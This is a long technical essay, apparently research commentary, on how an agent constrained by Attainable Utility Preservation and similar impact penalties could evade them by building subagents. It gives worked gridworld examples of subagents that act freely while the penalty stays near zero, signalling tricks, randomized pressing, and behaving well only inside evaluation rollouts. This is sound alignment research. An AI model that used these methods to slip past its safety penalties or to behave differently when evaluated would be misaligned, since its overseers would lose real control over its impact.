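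By definition, Qᵢ(s, build) is the expected auxiliary reward if A builds the subagent and then does whatever is best for that reward. Once the subagent exists, A can do one of two things. It can set about maximizing the auxiliary reward, in which case the subagent takes itself apart and A continues in a world without it. A is then where it would have been after idling for a turn, so it can expect Qᵢ(s, ∅). Or A can refrain from switching, so that the subagent goes to work. By the third premise, A then gets no more than Qᵢ(s, ∅). The better of the two is therefore

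Qᵢ(s, build) = Qᵢ(s, ∅)

This is true of every auxiliary reward in the set, so Penalty(s, build) = 0.

A does not actually pursue the auxiliary rewards. On the next turn it does nothing, the subagent remains intact, and the rule expires. From then on, the subagent can pursue the task reward without restriction, while A continues to do nothing and incurs no penalty.

The trick exploits the definition of attainable utility. A Q-value describes what would happen if A changed its goal, and the subagent is programmed to behave harmlessly only in that case. The penalty therefore measures A's power in a hypothetical world where the subagent has dismantled itself, rather than in the actual world. A reader of Armstrong's *Appendix* similarly explained that A imagines changing its own goals but treats the subagent as a known quantity, which A can design to respond suitably to the imagined change.

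Armstrong adds that self-dismantling is convenient but unnecessary, because the subagent could stay intact and help or hinder A just enough to keep A's attainable utility at Qᵢ(s, ∅). Its full help would presumably raise the utility above that value, and its full obstruction would lower it below. He would be surprised if no behavior in between matched the value exactly. If the subagent can randomize between helping and obstructing, some probability of helping always gives a match. Suppose A could expect 0.656 alone, 0.81 with the subagent's full help, and 0 with its full obstruction. A subagent that helps with probability 0.81 and otherwise obstructs then leaves the expectation at 0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 0.656.

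### Fixing the policy before the machine can move

A real subagent takes many steps to build, and each step has its own penalty. According to *In theory*, to avoid these penalties A must settle the subagent's policy first and build the subagent around it, rather than build a general-purpose subagent and then give it the right policy.

The reason is that a nearly finished general-purpose machine is useful for auxiliary rewards too. Suppose an auxiliary reward function gives 1 for reaching a red button ten moves away, and γ is 0.9. The agent has the parts for a machine that takes two turns to assemble and could carry the agent at twice its walking speed. The fastest way to reach the button is to assemble the machine and ride it, which takes seven turns. If the agent idles first, this takes eight turns, so Q for idling is 0.9⁸ = 0.430. The table shows three ways to take the first assembly step.

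| What the agent starts to build | Further turns needed to reach red | Q for red | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose machine, to program later | 6 | 0.9⁷ = 0.478 | 0.048 |
| A machine hardwired to do the task and nothing else | 10, on foot | 0.9¹¹ = 0.314 | 0.117 |
| A machine hardwired to do the task, but to get the agent to red in seven turns if it ever sets out for it | 7 | 0.9⁸ = 0.430 | 0 |

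Building the general-purpose machine raises the agent's attainable utility because it brings the agent a step closer to the red button, while building the single-minded machine lowers it by using up the parts. Only the machine with the promise built in from the first step leaves attainable utility unchanged, and the same promise keeps the penalty for the second step at 0. The programming also has to be difficult to change. If the agent could rewrite it just before finishing, the machine would in effect be a general-purpose one, and the penalty in the first row would apply.

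In a later and simpler gridworld, Armstrong has the robot build a subagent without legs and program it to do nothing for its first two turns and act freely after that. The robot adds the legs last. Without legs, the subagent can't get anywhere before the robot does, and once it has them, the program is already keeping it still. The two-turn timer is enough if the red button is close enough for the robot to reach it before the subagent moves. If the button is farther away, the robot needs the conditional rule, because in the imagined trip the subagent would start moving while the robot was still on its way.

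Flo, who summarized *Appendix* for the *Alignment Newsletter*, raised a doubt, which the second row of the table illustrates. Once subagents are possible, an agent's attainable utilities may depend mostly on which subagents it could build. If a subagent for one auxiliary reward is easier to build than a powerful general one, spending the materials on the general one could lower attainable utility for every auxiliary reward. Armstrong's answer would have to be a promise like the one in the third row, made separately for each auxiliary reward. The subagent would also have to make up for the parts and energy used to build it.

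### How strong the premises are

The first premise is the strongest assumption, because an agent's policy in a gridworld isn't an object on the grid that another robot could inspect. One reader of the series objected that reading minds breaks the usual separation between an agent's reasoning and its environment, so nobody can yet analyze the argument formally. The same reader expected that a version without mind-reading exists. A commenter on *Appendix* accepted the set-up but wanted it stated openly that the robot gains new abilities in this set-up, such as making requests of the subagent and programming it with policies that depend on past events as well as the current state.

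Armstrong replied that the subagent doesn't need to know anything. It can react to what A does, such as by getting out of the way as soon as A moves towards the red button. This works if the best first move for each auxiliary reward looks different from what A will actually do. It fails for an auxiliary reward whose best plan begins with waiting a turn, because an idle A would look the same in both cases. A could agree on a signal with the subagent instead, but giving the signal takes a turn. At γ = 0.9, a lost turn lowers every attainable utility by 10%. At the 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, it lowers them by 0.4%, which is a penalty of about 0.003 after scaling and applying λ = 0.67. So under the weaker version of the premise, the construction incurs a small penalty instead of none.

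A subagent that only watches behavior has another problem if it responds differently to different auxiliary rewards. Suppose it would carry A east if A seemed to want a red button there, but would obstruct A if A seemed to want a green button in the same place. If A wanted green, it would do best to act at first as though it wanted red. Since a Q-value is calculated for the best available policy, A's attainable utility for green would include the benefit of this deception, and the penalty would no longer be zero.

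*In theory* argues that even with thousands of auxiliary rewards, the subagent never has to keep every attainable utility constant at once, because it sees which reward A is pursuing and only has to do so for that reward. This argument works if the subagent can read A's whole policy. If it can only watch A's first few moves, self-dismantling is the safer design, because the subagent responds the same way for every auxiliary reward and A gains nothing by pretending to pursue a different one.

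More auxiliary rewards also make the third premise harder to satisfy. The working policy has to be good for the task and must produce no more of any auxiliary reward than A could have obtained by trying. Armstrong considers it very likely that policies that meet the second condition exist, since a subagent that isn't aiming at a reward will usually collect less of it than an agent that is. He thinks the difficulty is finding one that is also good for the task. The premise is bound to fail for at least one auxiliary reward, the task reward itself. The subagent is meant to do better at the task than A could, so A's attainable utility for the task rises as soon as the subagent exists.

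Readers also disagreed about how much freedom the subagent has. It inherits A's goal, including the penalty on changes in A's attainable utilities, but has no penalty on its own power. One commenter didn't see why the inherited penalty would constrain the subagent only mildly, since irreversibly weakening A would carry a large penalty. With the stepwise baseline, the constraint lasts for a single turn, because once A is idle, the penalty is zero whether the subagent weakens A, strengthens it or leaves it alone.

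Naiff and Goel note that the subagent must not be under the agent's control when it begins to act, since its actions would then count as the agent's own. The same reasoning limits this caveat. Control matters at the moment of completion, because a finished machine that obeyed A would let A reach the auxiliary rewards sooner, and the step that finished it would incur a penalty. After that, the orders A could give but doesn't are equally available in the baseline. If the subagent in the corridor learned to teleport and then offered to carry the robot anywhere, the robot's attainable utility for the red button would jump, but an idle robot would still incur no penalty.

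Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, is more hopeful about penalties that preserve an agent's flexibility, such as one that applies if a car-making agent loses its ability to produce electric cars. Where resources are limited and the future is uncertain, he expects such penalties to give the agent an incentive to build only subagents that it can easily stop or re-target. Armstrong's subagent fits this expectation, since it takes itself apart if A switches to an auxiliary reward, but A never will switch. A subagent that its maker can stop is a safeguard for people only if the maker has an incentive to stop it in the cases that worry them, and AUP provides no such incentive.

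*In theory* relies on a generic argument that a superintelligent agent should be able to carry out all the building steps with little penalty in most situations, because this is possible in some situations and nobody has proved it impossible in general. Armstrong rightly calls this the part of his case with the most to criticize. The lack of an impossibility proof is very weak evidence about how many real situations offer a suitable set of parts and a policy that satisfies every constraint. But even a weak argument is a problem for designers. Anyone who wants to rely on AUP to contain a very capable agent needs some assurance that no such route exists, and a single worked example shows that the formula alone doesn't provide it. The argument gives much less reason to predict that any particular agent would take the route.

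### Earlier versions of the objection

Armstrong wrote about subagents as a problem for AI control in 2015, before anyone had proposed AUP. The specific objection to AUP developed in 2018, when Turner, posting as TurnTrout, published an early version of the method. He argued that creating a high-impact successor would be about as impactful as being that successor, because the penalty doesn't depend on who is to blame. He had also listed ways to cheat his penalty, including one similar to the later subagent construction. In it, a device detects which goal the agent is pursuing and shows it suitable observations, so that its attainable utilities stay the same while it freely maximizes its real goal.

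Commenters on TurnTrout's post raised several versions of the objection. One compared turning off the agent's observations for an hour with releasing a subagent that kills all humans and replaces them with robots that behave as the humans would have. Auxiliary rewards that depend only on the agent's observations, or on how the "humans" act, might not distinguish the two actions. The commenter concluded that the method depends crucially on choosing good auxiliary rewards.

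Another comment describes a method that needs no intelligent subagent. Suppose an agent could seize control in 100 steps, and would do this first under any auxiliary reward. It builds a device that delays it by one step if it goes all 100 steps without a noop. If the agent does a noop at any given step of the plan and then continues, it loses one step but avoids the delay, so it has control after 101 steps. If it never does a noop, the device delays it, and it again has control after 101 steps. The two attainable utilities are equal at every step, so the agent can carry out the entire plan with no penalty, finishing one step later than it would have without the device.

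A third commenter came closest to Armstrong's later argument. The commenter's example has only three goals, A, B and R, and R is the agent's real one. The agent has free control over A and none over B, and wants to keep it that way while it pursues R. It could build a very powerful R-maximizer that "would switch to maximizing A if AUP asked nicely". The agent would then keep its ability to get A and gain no control over B, and the R-maximizer would keep pursuing R because the agent would never ask it to switch.

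When Armstrong published his posts in 2020, a reader commented under *Appendix* that the idea sounded like a comment they had made on Turner's post, and the reply was "Yep". Armstrong added the corridor, the explicit premises and the distinction between having a subagent and assembling one. Turner accepted that the problem was real and, in the same discussion, called it "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". He also compared it to an agent tampering with its own reward signal, a problem he thought came from how people had written the objective, not from the difficulty of specifying human values.

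### Experiments with agents that could build others

No published experiment appears to have shown a trained agent evading AUP in this way. The gridworlds in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* contain nothing an agent could use to build a second agent. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that AUP scales to complex environments. That is good evidence that AUP can reduce ordinary side effects outside tiny grids, but it has little bearing on an agent that can design another agent.

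Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates a toy universe in which an agent that makes cars can, at the third time step, create a successor agent with a given reward function. The agent avoided creating successors whose reward functions were materially different from its own, and in several cases it was indifferent. It had no AUP penalty, and the simulator computed its best actions instead of training it, so the simulation doesn't test Armstrong's argument. The result doesn't count against the argument either, because an agent that creates only successors with its own reward function could still build Armstrong's subagent. The two can share exactly the same reward function, with a penalty term that refers to the first agent by name.

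The corridor would make a reasonable first test. It is small enough for a program to compute the best policy exactly, and the calculation above already predicts that, for a suitable λ and a long enough corridor, the best policy is to build a subagent. The calculation doesn't show whether an agent learning by trial and error would find that policy. Such an agent would have to assemble and program a working machine by accident, probably many times, before it could learn anything from the reward at the far end of the corridor.

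## Whether inaction rollouts detect a subagent

The robot in Armstrong's corridor only compares states one step ahead. Victoria Krakovna saw little point in testing the stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts, since an agent can then exploit delayed effects without building a subagent. With inaction rollouts, the agent predicts what a subagent will do if the agent itself does nothing further, so the subagent's future actions could add to the penalty on the turn when the agent builds it. Krakovna and Armstrong argued about this in February 2020, mostly in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*.

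In that post, Armstrong claims that under the stepwise baseline a subagent "completely undermines all impact measures", including the twenty billion questions measure. This is plausible without rollouts, because a newly built subagent has changed very few variables and its maker idles from then on. With rollouts, the claim fails for twenty billion questions, because if the subagent is going to move the Shanghai index, the index differs between the two rollouts as soon as the subagent exists. AUP is the harder case because it depends on what the first agent could obtain.

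### The exchange

1. Krakovna treats a subagent as a delayed effect. The rollouts compare the agent's action followed by k noops with k + 1 noops. If the subagent collects an auxiliary reward while its maker idles, only the first sequence contains that reward, so the agent incurs a penalty for building the subagent.
2. She gives two reasons why rollouts would miss the subagent in the corridor. Only the first robot can earn the reward for the red button, and the subagent goes to the blue button instead. Rollouts would register the subagent if any robot could earn the reward and the subagent pressed red.
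3. She concludes that an agent can only get away with subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary rewards. Designers can therefore choose rewards that a subagent is bound to achieve, such as a reward for reaching any state except the one before its creation.
4. Armstrong objects that this requires a general way to identify subagents, which he suspects is impossible. Krakovna replies that designers only need to recognize the starting state.
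5. Armstrong also insists that the penalty has to exceed the penalty for the agent's other useful plans. Krakovna agrees that this comparison matters. She had only wanted to show that creating a subagent doesn't avoid penalties.
6. In a separate post, *(In)action rollouts* (2020), Armstrong argues that a subagent able to tell the rollout from the actual course of events can behave well only in the rollout.
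7. If the agent does nothing in both, the subagent can't tell them apart. Both Armstrong and Krakovna then regard building it as a switch from the stepwise baseline to an inaction baseline that starts at that moment. Krakovna adds that the agent may benefit from the switch.

### The reward for any other state

Krakovna is right that her auxiliary reward doesn't require a definition of a subagent, because a program only has to check whether the current state equals one stored state. But the reward is just as sensitive to everything else the agent does. If the agent moves one square to the left and then idles, the world is no longer in its starting state, and the penalty is the same as if the agent had built a subagent.

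An agent that moves before building the subagent avoids the penalty under this reward, because neither rollout is then in the starting state. The reward also assumes a world in which nothing happens unless the agent acts. If a leaf falls during the rollout without a subagent, that rollout also reaches a new state. So the example shows that a rollout can detect a subagent, but the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer a harmless plan to building a subagent.

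Armstrong's demand for a comparison can be written as an inequality. Let g be the task reward from building and using the subagent and D the total penalty, and let g′ and D′ be the same quantities for the best safe plan. The agent builds the subagent if

g − βD > g′ − βD′

Doing nothing forever always has the lowest penalty, so designers who want the agent to act set β low enough for at least one useful plan to be worth its penalty. Armstrong thinks creating a subagent would often be worth its penalty too, because an intelligent machine can control the auxiliary rewards much more finely than ordinary actions can. He calls this plausible but gives no estimate of D for any realistic task.

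### When the rollout differs from what the agent does

*(In)action rollouts* allows any rollout policy π₀, not just noops, and Lindner and colleagues wanted an alternative to noops for their own reasons. To calculate the penalty for building a subagent, the agent A imagines following π₀ for some number of turns and then switching to an auxiliary reward. In reality, A idles once the subagent exists. If π₀ begins with anything other than a noop, the subagent can tell from A's first idle turn that it isn't in the rollout.

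*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gives the subagent two rules. The subagent preserves A's ability to obtain the auxiliary reward while A follows π₀, and does as it pleases as soon as A departs from π₀. Taken literally, these rules don't work, because the calculation assumes that A eventually leaves π₀ to pursue the auxiliary reward, which would trigger the second rule. The version in *(In)action rollouts* avoids this by having the subagent recognize the whole imagined sequence, including A's pursuit of the reward.

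Suppose an agent, A, is five moves from a red button, and the only auxiliary reward gives 1 the first time any robot stands on the button. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, A's attainable utility is 0.9⁵ = 0.590. In one action, A can build a subagent four moves from the button, and the subagent's shortest route to its task crosses the button. The subagent stays put while A rotates in place or walks toward the button. Once it has seen A idle for one time step, it sets off, and A can't call it back.

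The table gives A's attainable utility during a three-step rollout under two rollout policies.

| Turns into the rollout | No subagent | Subagent, A turns on the spot | Subagent, A idles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.810 |

If the rollout consists of turning on the spot, the subagent never moves. A could reach the button in five turns either by walking there or by idling for one turn and letting the subagent get there in another four. The penalty for building the subagent is therefore zero. In reality, A idles and the subagent leaves, crossing the red button five turns after its creation. A incurs no penalty on any of those turns.

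If the rollout consists of noops, the same subagent sets off during the rollout, and A would only have to wait for it to press the button. Adding up the differences after one, two and three turns gives a penalty of 0.42 for building the subagent.

The subagent's distance of four moves from the button matters. If it were two moves away, A could release it by idling and have the button pressed after three turns. A's attainable utility would then be 0.729 even in the rollout, and building the subagent would incur a penalty. So this version still needs the premise, from Armstrong's earlier construction, that the subagent's real work yields no more of the auxiliary reward than A could have obtained without it.

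### Signaling that the rollout is over

When π₀ is the noop, A needs another way to tell the subagent that events are real. *(In)action rollouts* suggests using an action that is almost a noop and has a tiny penalty. It adds in a footnote that A might attach a message to its action without affecting the outside world.

Armstrong used a similar idea in the first version of the illustrated post, where A released the subagent by spinning, and a reader found the flaw in it. If A only waits, nothing happens, but if A spins and then waits, the subagent moves around. The difference between these futures counts toward the penalty for spinning. Armstrong accepted the objection and corrected the post. The objection applies equally to the near-noop, since everything the subagent does after its release is an effect of the signal.

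In the example, suppose the subagent stays put while A idles, but sets off after A turns on the spot. In this case, building the subagent adds nothing to the penalty. But once A turns, A's attainable utility over the next three noops is 0.729, 0.810 and 0.900, compared with 0.590 each time if A had idled. The penalty for turning, which is the signal to the subagent, is 0.67. The following table also includes a baseline in which A turns on the spot instead of idling.

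| Action in the stepwise baseline | Rollout policy | Action that releases the subagent | Penalty for building | Penalty for releasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Turn | Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Idle | Idle | Idle | 0.42 | 0 |
| Idle | Idle | Turn | 0 | 0.67 |
| Turn | Turn | Idle | 0 | 0.67 |

(0.42 is lower than 0.67 only because the subagent spends the first turn of that rollout watching A.)

The trick works in the first row because idling is both the free action and the signal. It would also work with the two policies swapped. Armstrong told the same reader that his argument shows why designers should use one policy for both purposes. Another reader asked how the trick could work if π₀ were inaction, and Armstrong replied that it couldn't. The illustrated post also states that a subagent would never be completely free in that case.

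Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues use noops for both the stepwise baseline and the rollouts, so the trick doesn't work on either version as published, but it could work on modified ones. In a comment on Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to replace the noop in the stepwise baseline. If the rollouts still consisted of noops, they would no longer match the baseline, and the trick could work. Rollouts that follow the agent's own current policy don't have this problem, because an agent that intends to idle after building the subagent also idles in the rollout.

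A subagent can also evade a rollout that stops after a fixed number of steps by waiting. If it sets off only after seeing A idle for four turns in a row, it has not moved by the end of a three-step rollout. At that point, A would have to idle once more and then wait four turns for the button, which is no faster than walking. The penalty is therefore zero with noops throughout, and A keeps 0.9³ = 0.729 of its discounted task reward. Waiting is less useful against a discounted sum that never stops, because for a permanent loss each turn of delay reduces the penalty and the task reward by the same factor.

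### Whether the subagent's rule is well defined

Krakovna had trouble following *(In)action rollouts*. She asked in what sense A implements a policy of pursuing auxiliary rewards if it idles forever, and how one chooses the length of the rollout and the auxiliary reward that follows it. She also doubted that a subagent could keep the attainable utility for every auxiliary reward at its baseline value, at every rollout length, unless it did nothing.

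Armstrong answered the first two by distinguishing what A actually does from the hypothetical actions in the penalty formula. A idles, perhaps while giving the subagent some extra information, and the formula covers every combination of rollout length and auxiliary reward. His answer to the third depends on how early the subagent can tell which auxiliary reward A would pursue. A subagent that can tell at once only has to get one attainable utility right, while one that has to wait until the rollout ends must stay able to adjust all of them until then. Armstrong notes that this rewards a subagent for quickly gaining control over the auxiliary rewards, which is close to the opposite of what AUP is for.

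He promised a clearer account with examples. The illustrated post that followed six days later covers rollouts only for a single auxiliary reward, so Krakovna's third question is still open.

How hard the subagent's job is also depends on how the penalty combines values from different times. In Krakovna and colleagues' discounted sum, with γ = 0.9, an attainable utility that is 0.1 too high on one turn and 0.111 too low on the next leaves the total unchanged. The subagent can exploit this even when every rollout consists of noops. *(In)action rollouts* describes a stricter measure that compares the values separately at each time and adds up the results, so errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. Under Turner and colleagues' single check, the subagent only has to get the attainable utility right at one known moment.

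The reader who noticed the problem with spinning also worried that the definition was circular. The subagent's behavior depends on which action is best for A's auxiliary reward, which in turn depends on how the subagent will behave. The reader suggested using modal logic or proving that a non-circular version exists. Armstrong answered that A wrote the subagent's program, so it knows how the subagent will react, and that the subagent could run the same calculation to check what A is doing.

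The worry doesn't apply to the small example, because its subagent responds to visible actions and never calculates what is best for A. If such a program is fixed in advance, the subagent is part of A's environment, and A's attainable utility is well defined. The difficulty returns when a designer, or A itself, looks for a program that makes that utility equal the baseline. A distance of four moves was enough in the example, but Armstrong doesn't prove that a suitable program exists in general.

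### Why the agent may want the baseline fixed

When both policies are noops, A is penalized only on the turn when it builds the subagent. The penalty on that turn comes from comparing a rollout that contains an idle A and the subagent with one that contains an idle A without it. A reader objected that the stepwise baseline normally restarts at every step, so it isn't an inaction baseline. Armstrong agreed about the normal case but pointed out that an agent that only idles never produces another difference. The agent has slightly more control than under a true initial inaction baseline, because it chooses when to build the subagent.

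Restricting A's power then mainly restricts what the subagent does. Armstrong expects that the subagent in the corridor could no longer press the red button but could still learn to teleport.

Krakovna thinks A can benefit because of the winding road example, in which twenty turns of the wheel added up to a penalty of 4.4. If A instead builds an automatic driver while the car is moving, the car stays intact in the rollout with the driver, which has a value of 1, but crashes after two steps in the rollout without it, which has a value of 0.19. A therefore incurs a single penalty of 0.81. If A builds the driver before the car leaves, the car is intact in both rollouts, and the penalty for that auxiliary reward is 0. Krakovna called this a general problem with inaction rollouts that still needed fixing.

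Her door example gives A another reason to build a subagent. If A builds a machine that goes to the store and closes the door on the way out, the rollout includes the door closing, so A avoids the penalty of 0.9 for the broken vase. People would probably prefer this outcome. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty applies to each of A's own actions separately but to the subagent's actions as a complete plan, whether that plan is careful or dangerous.

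The underlying problem is that A's preferences are inconsistent over time. Once A is outside, it no longer has a reason to close the door. A subagent with a fixed program removes that later choice. Armstrong made the general point about time-inconsistency in a comment on Krakovna's July post. Turner, commenting on *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020), thought that solving this inconsistency without bringing back interference or offsetting would get researchers much closer to dealing with subagents.

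One reader suggested comparing the current state with the actual previous state instead of an imagined one. A would then incur a penalty, even while idling, whenever the subagent changed A's attainable utilities. Armstrong replied that this would distort the comparison for auxiliary rewards that fluctuate with time and wouldn't prevent A from creating a subagent. Turner liked the same baseline when it came up again in July but found that it gives an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. An agent that is running and could resist being switched off has high attainable utilities, and letting people switch it off would lower all of them.

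## What a subagent gains when the baseline is fixed at the start

Under the initial inaction baseline, an agent that has built a subagent can't reduce its penalty to zero by going idle, because the baseline contains no subagent. Suppose an agent has an attainable utility of 0.43 in the baseline, and building a subagent raises its actual attainable utility to 0.90. If the agent then idles for 20 turns, its penalty for those turns is 20 × 0.47 = 9.4 before weighting. Under the stepwise baseline, it would be 0.

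Because the baseline is fixed at the start, a subagent's effects on A's attainable utilities count toward the penalty for as long as they last. Armstrong found that how much protection this gives depends on whether the penalty applies to losses of power or to gains.

### The power of the agent and the power of the pair

Let v(s; π) be A's expected auxiliary reward from state s if it follows policy π. A's attainable utility V(s) is the maximum of v(s; π) over all policies. A's excess power is P = V(sₜ) − V(s′ₜ), where s′ₜ is the baseline state. A penalty on losses uses max(−P, 0), and a penalty on gains uses max(P, 0).

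Once a subagent exists, the outcome depends on what both machines do. A wrote the subagent's program, so the subagent's behavior can depend on A's. Let σ(π) be the policy the subagent follows if A follows π. There are then two quantities to compare:

P(A) = max over π of v(sₜ; π, σ(π)) − V(s′ₜ)

P(pair) = max over π and ρ of v(sₜ; π, ρ) − V(s′ₜ)

Here ρ can be any policy the subagent's body could carry out, regardless of how the subagent is programmed. P(pair) is how far the two machines could raise the auxiliary reward above the baseline value if both acted only to raise it. Designers would like to limit P(pair), but unless they can identify subagents, they can only penalize P(A).

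P(pair) is never smaller than P(A), because every combination of π and σ(π) is also a combination of some π and ρ, and adding options can't lower a maximum.

**Losses.** Because P(pair) ≥ P(A), it follows that

max(−P(pair), 0) ≤ max(−P(A), 0)

This is true for each auxiliary reward and, since the weights aren't negative, for the weighted sum. If the penalty keeps A's loss of power small, the pair's loss is at least as small. The proof doesn't depend on the subagent's program or the choice of auxiliary rewards.

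**Gains.** For gains the inequality runs the other way, so a small P(A) puts no upper limit on P(pair). But it does limit what actually happens. Let π* be the policy that A really follows, such as idling forever. A's attainable utility is a maximum over all its policies, including π*, so

v(sₜ; π*, σ(π*)) − V(s′ₜ) ≤ P(A)

The left side is the auxiliary reward that the two machines will actually produce, minus the baseline value. If A has no measured gain, the difference can't be positive.

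The table gives an example of each case.

| | Baseline | A alone | Pair | Measured change | Pair's real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subagent is strong and won't help A | 5 | 5 | 20 | Gain of 0 | Gain of 15 |
| A gives up some of its parts to build the subagent | 5 | 2 | 4 | Loss of 3 | Loss of 1 |

In the first row, A has no plan that yields more than 5, because the subagent won't cooperate. Together they could obtain 20, and A incurs no penalty for this ability. But they can't be on course to obtain more than 5, because A could then expect more than 5 by letting events proceed, which would raise the measured gain. In the second row, the penalty overstates the pair's loss, so it is stricter than necessary.

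A penalty on gains therefore limits A's ability to affect the auxiliary reward, but it limits only the subagent's acts.

### The red button and the blue button

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows both results in the gridworld where the robot adds its subagent's legs last. The task reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. A starts eight moves from the red button. Nothing moves unless a robot moves it, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9, A's attainable utility in the baseline is always 0.9⁸ = 0.430.

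Two corridors lead to the blue button. The short one takes nine turns and passes directly above the red button. The long one takes 28 turns and stays at least eight moves from the red button. A one-way door just before the blue button stops robots from coming back.

Suppose first that the penalty applies only to gains and has a weight of 1. If A takes the short corridor, its attainable utility on the square above the red button is 0.9, which is 0.47 more than in the baseline. A's distance from the button falls from seven moves to one along the way, and the penalties for these steps total at least 1.68 before discounting. The task reward is at most 1, so A takes the long corridor and receives 0.9²⁸ = 0.052.

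A can do better by building a subagent and sending it down the short corridor. If construction takes ten turns, the blue button is pressed after 19 turns, for a discounted task reward of 0.9¹⁹ = 0.135. Building is worthwhile whenever it takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs little penalty itself.

The subagent also passes directly above the red button, where it could press the button in one move, so the pair's attainable utility is 0.9. But the penalty depends on what would happen if A switched to pursuing the red button, and A is still eight moves away, so the measured gain is 0 even though the pair's real gain is 0.47.

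This only works if A can't control the subagent. If the subagent obeyed when A shouted "go south!", A's best plan for the red button would be to shout. Its attainable utility would then be 0.9, and it would incur the same penalty as if it stood there itself. An obedient subagent would therefore have to take the long corridor. A's attainable utility is the maximum over all its policies π, including those that give the subagent orders, so any help A could call on counts as A's own power.

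Removing the one-way door makes the subagent more attractive. The last part of the long corridor is then fewer than eight moves from red, so A incurs penalties on either route. A still incurs none while it stays idle and has an independent subagent. Building the subagent can therefore be A's best plan even if doing so incurs a moderate penalty.

### Why the subagent may not press the red button

Now suppose the red button lies across the short corridor, so that any robot using the corridor has to step on the button. As soon as an independent subagent starts moving, A could get the auxiliary reward by waiting. A's attainable utility rises from 0.478 when the subagent is seven moves away to 1 when it reaches the button. Over those eight turns, the penalties total 2.25 before discounting.

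With a penalty this large, A would program the subagent to go the long way around. The subagent can still come close to the red button on that route, because A gains nothing from the subagent being close if the subagent never steps on the button.

A change to the auxiliary reward makes the difference between what an agent can do and what it does clearer. Suppose the reward is given only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can now cross the button without collecting the reward, by pausing on it for one extra turn. A would be penalized for doing the same, because its attainable utility is calculated as if it wanted the reward, and an agent that wanted the reward wouldn't pause for the extra turn. So A's attainable utility rises as it approaches the button, even if it intends to cancel the reward.

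Armstrong therefore compares the subagent's position to that of an agent under the twenty billion questions penalty, which penalizes changes in the world but not the power to make them. The comparison is a little too generous to AUP. Twenty billion questions would compare pressing the red button with what would have happened if A had done nothing, in which case nobody would have pressed it. The bound derived above compares what the machines can expect with the 0.430 that A *could have* obtained in the baseline.

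A subagent could exploit this difference by acting at random. Suppose it stands beside the red button and steps onto it with a probability of 8% each turn, but stops for good if A sets out for the button. A can then expect 0.430 if it walks, the same as in the baseline, and 0.419 if it waits. The measured gain is therefore 0 until the subagent presses the button, which it has a 98% chance of doing within 50 turns. The penalty on the turn of the press is at most 1 − 0.430 = 0.57, compared with 2.25 for the subagent that walks straight to the button.

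This trick fails if the penalty also applies to losses. The red button gives a reward only once, so A's attainable utility is 0 after the press, and A incurs a penalty of 0.430 on every later turn.

The subagent's program also has to include the limit on actions. Even after it is clear that A isn't pursuing the auxiliary reward, the subagent has to avoid anything that would raise that reward above the baseline value.

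### Giving away the only legs

Armstrong illustrates losses by moving the red button to a place off the long corridor, 15 moves from A. The baseline value is then 0.9¹⁵ = 0.206, and the penalty applies only if A's attainable utility falls below that value.

An independent subagent can go straight to the blue button without a penalty while A stays where it is. A is still just as able to reach the red button, alone or with the subagent, so the penalty hasn't missed any loss of ability.

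A harder case arises when the available parts don't include legs. To build a subagent that can walk, A has to give it its own legs and can then no longer reach the red button itself. If the subagent is independent, one of two things happens:

- The subagent doesn't reach the red button within 15 turns. A's attainable utility is then below 0.206, so A incurs a penalty.
- The subagent reaches the red button in time. A incurs no penalty on the way, because it could get the reward by waiting. But the button pays only once, so A's attainable utility then falls to 0 and stays there.

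In the second case, A incurs a penalty of 0.206 on every turn after the press. With γ at 0.9, these penalties add up to about 2.1 after discounting, more than the task reward. So A can't use an independent subagent to escape the penalty.

A can use an obedient subagent. If the subagent would go to the red button on A's order, A's attainable utility stays high enough even though A can't move. A can then send the subagent straight past the red button to the blue one. This is consistent with the proof because A and the subagent together have lost no power.

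An obedient subagent adds to A's measured power. A therefore does better to give up control of it when the penalty applies to gains, but when the penalty applies to losses, the added power makes up for whatever A gave away to build the subagent.

### Penalizing changes in both directions

AUP penalizes the absolute value of the change, which is the sum of the two one-sided penalties:

|P| = max(P, 0) + max(−P, 0)

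Both results therefore apply. If A's total penalty is small, the pair can't have lost much power, and the auxiliary reward the pair actually produces can't be far above the baseline value. But the pair's ability to produce more is still unlimited.

In the original gridworld, the absolute value means that A incurs a penalty on every square that isn't exactly eight moves from red, including most of the long corridor. But if A stays at its starting square and sends an independent subagent down the short corridor, A's attainable utility remains 0.430, so there is no penalty for gains or losses. Adding a penalty on losses therefore makes building a subagent more attractive compared with walking.

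If A has to give up its legs, the subagent needs to obey A without making A more powerful. The illustrated post has the subagent stay within eight moves of the red button and promise to take exactly eight turns to get there if A asks. A subagent three moves away would wait five turns before obeying. A's attainable utility is then 0.430. The subagent must also be able to return from the blue button to keep its promise, so this plan only works without the one-way door.

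Armstrong compares this to keeping very little cash while carrying a bank card. If the auxiliary reward were the amount of cash he had on him, he could spend or drop his money and still withdraw more.

His general version starts with A so crippled that it can only idle or ask the subagent to increase a particular auxiliary reward. The subagent then has to satisfy two conditions for each auxiliary reward:

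1. As long as A idles, the expected auxiliary reward never exceeds the baseline value, on this turn or any later one.
2. If A asks, the subagent is able to raise the expected auxiliary reward to at least the baseline value.

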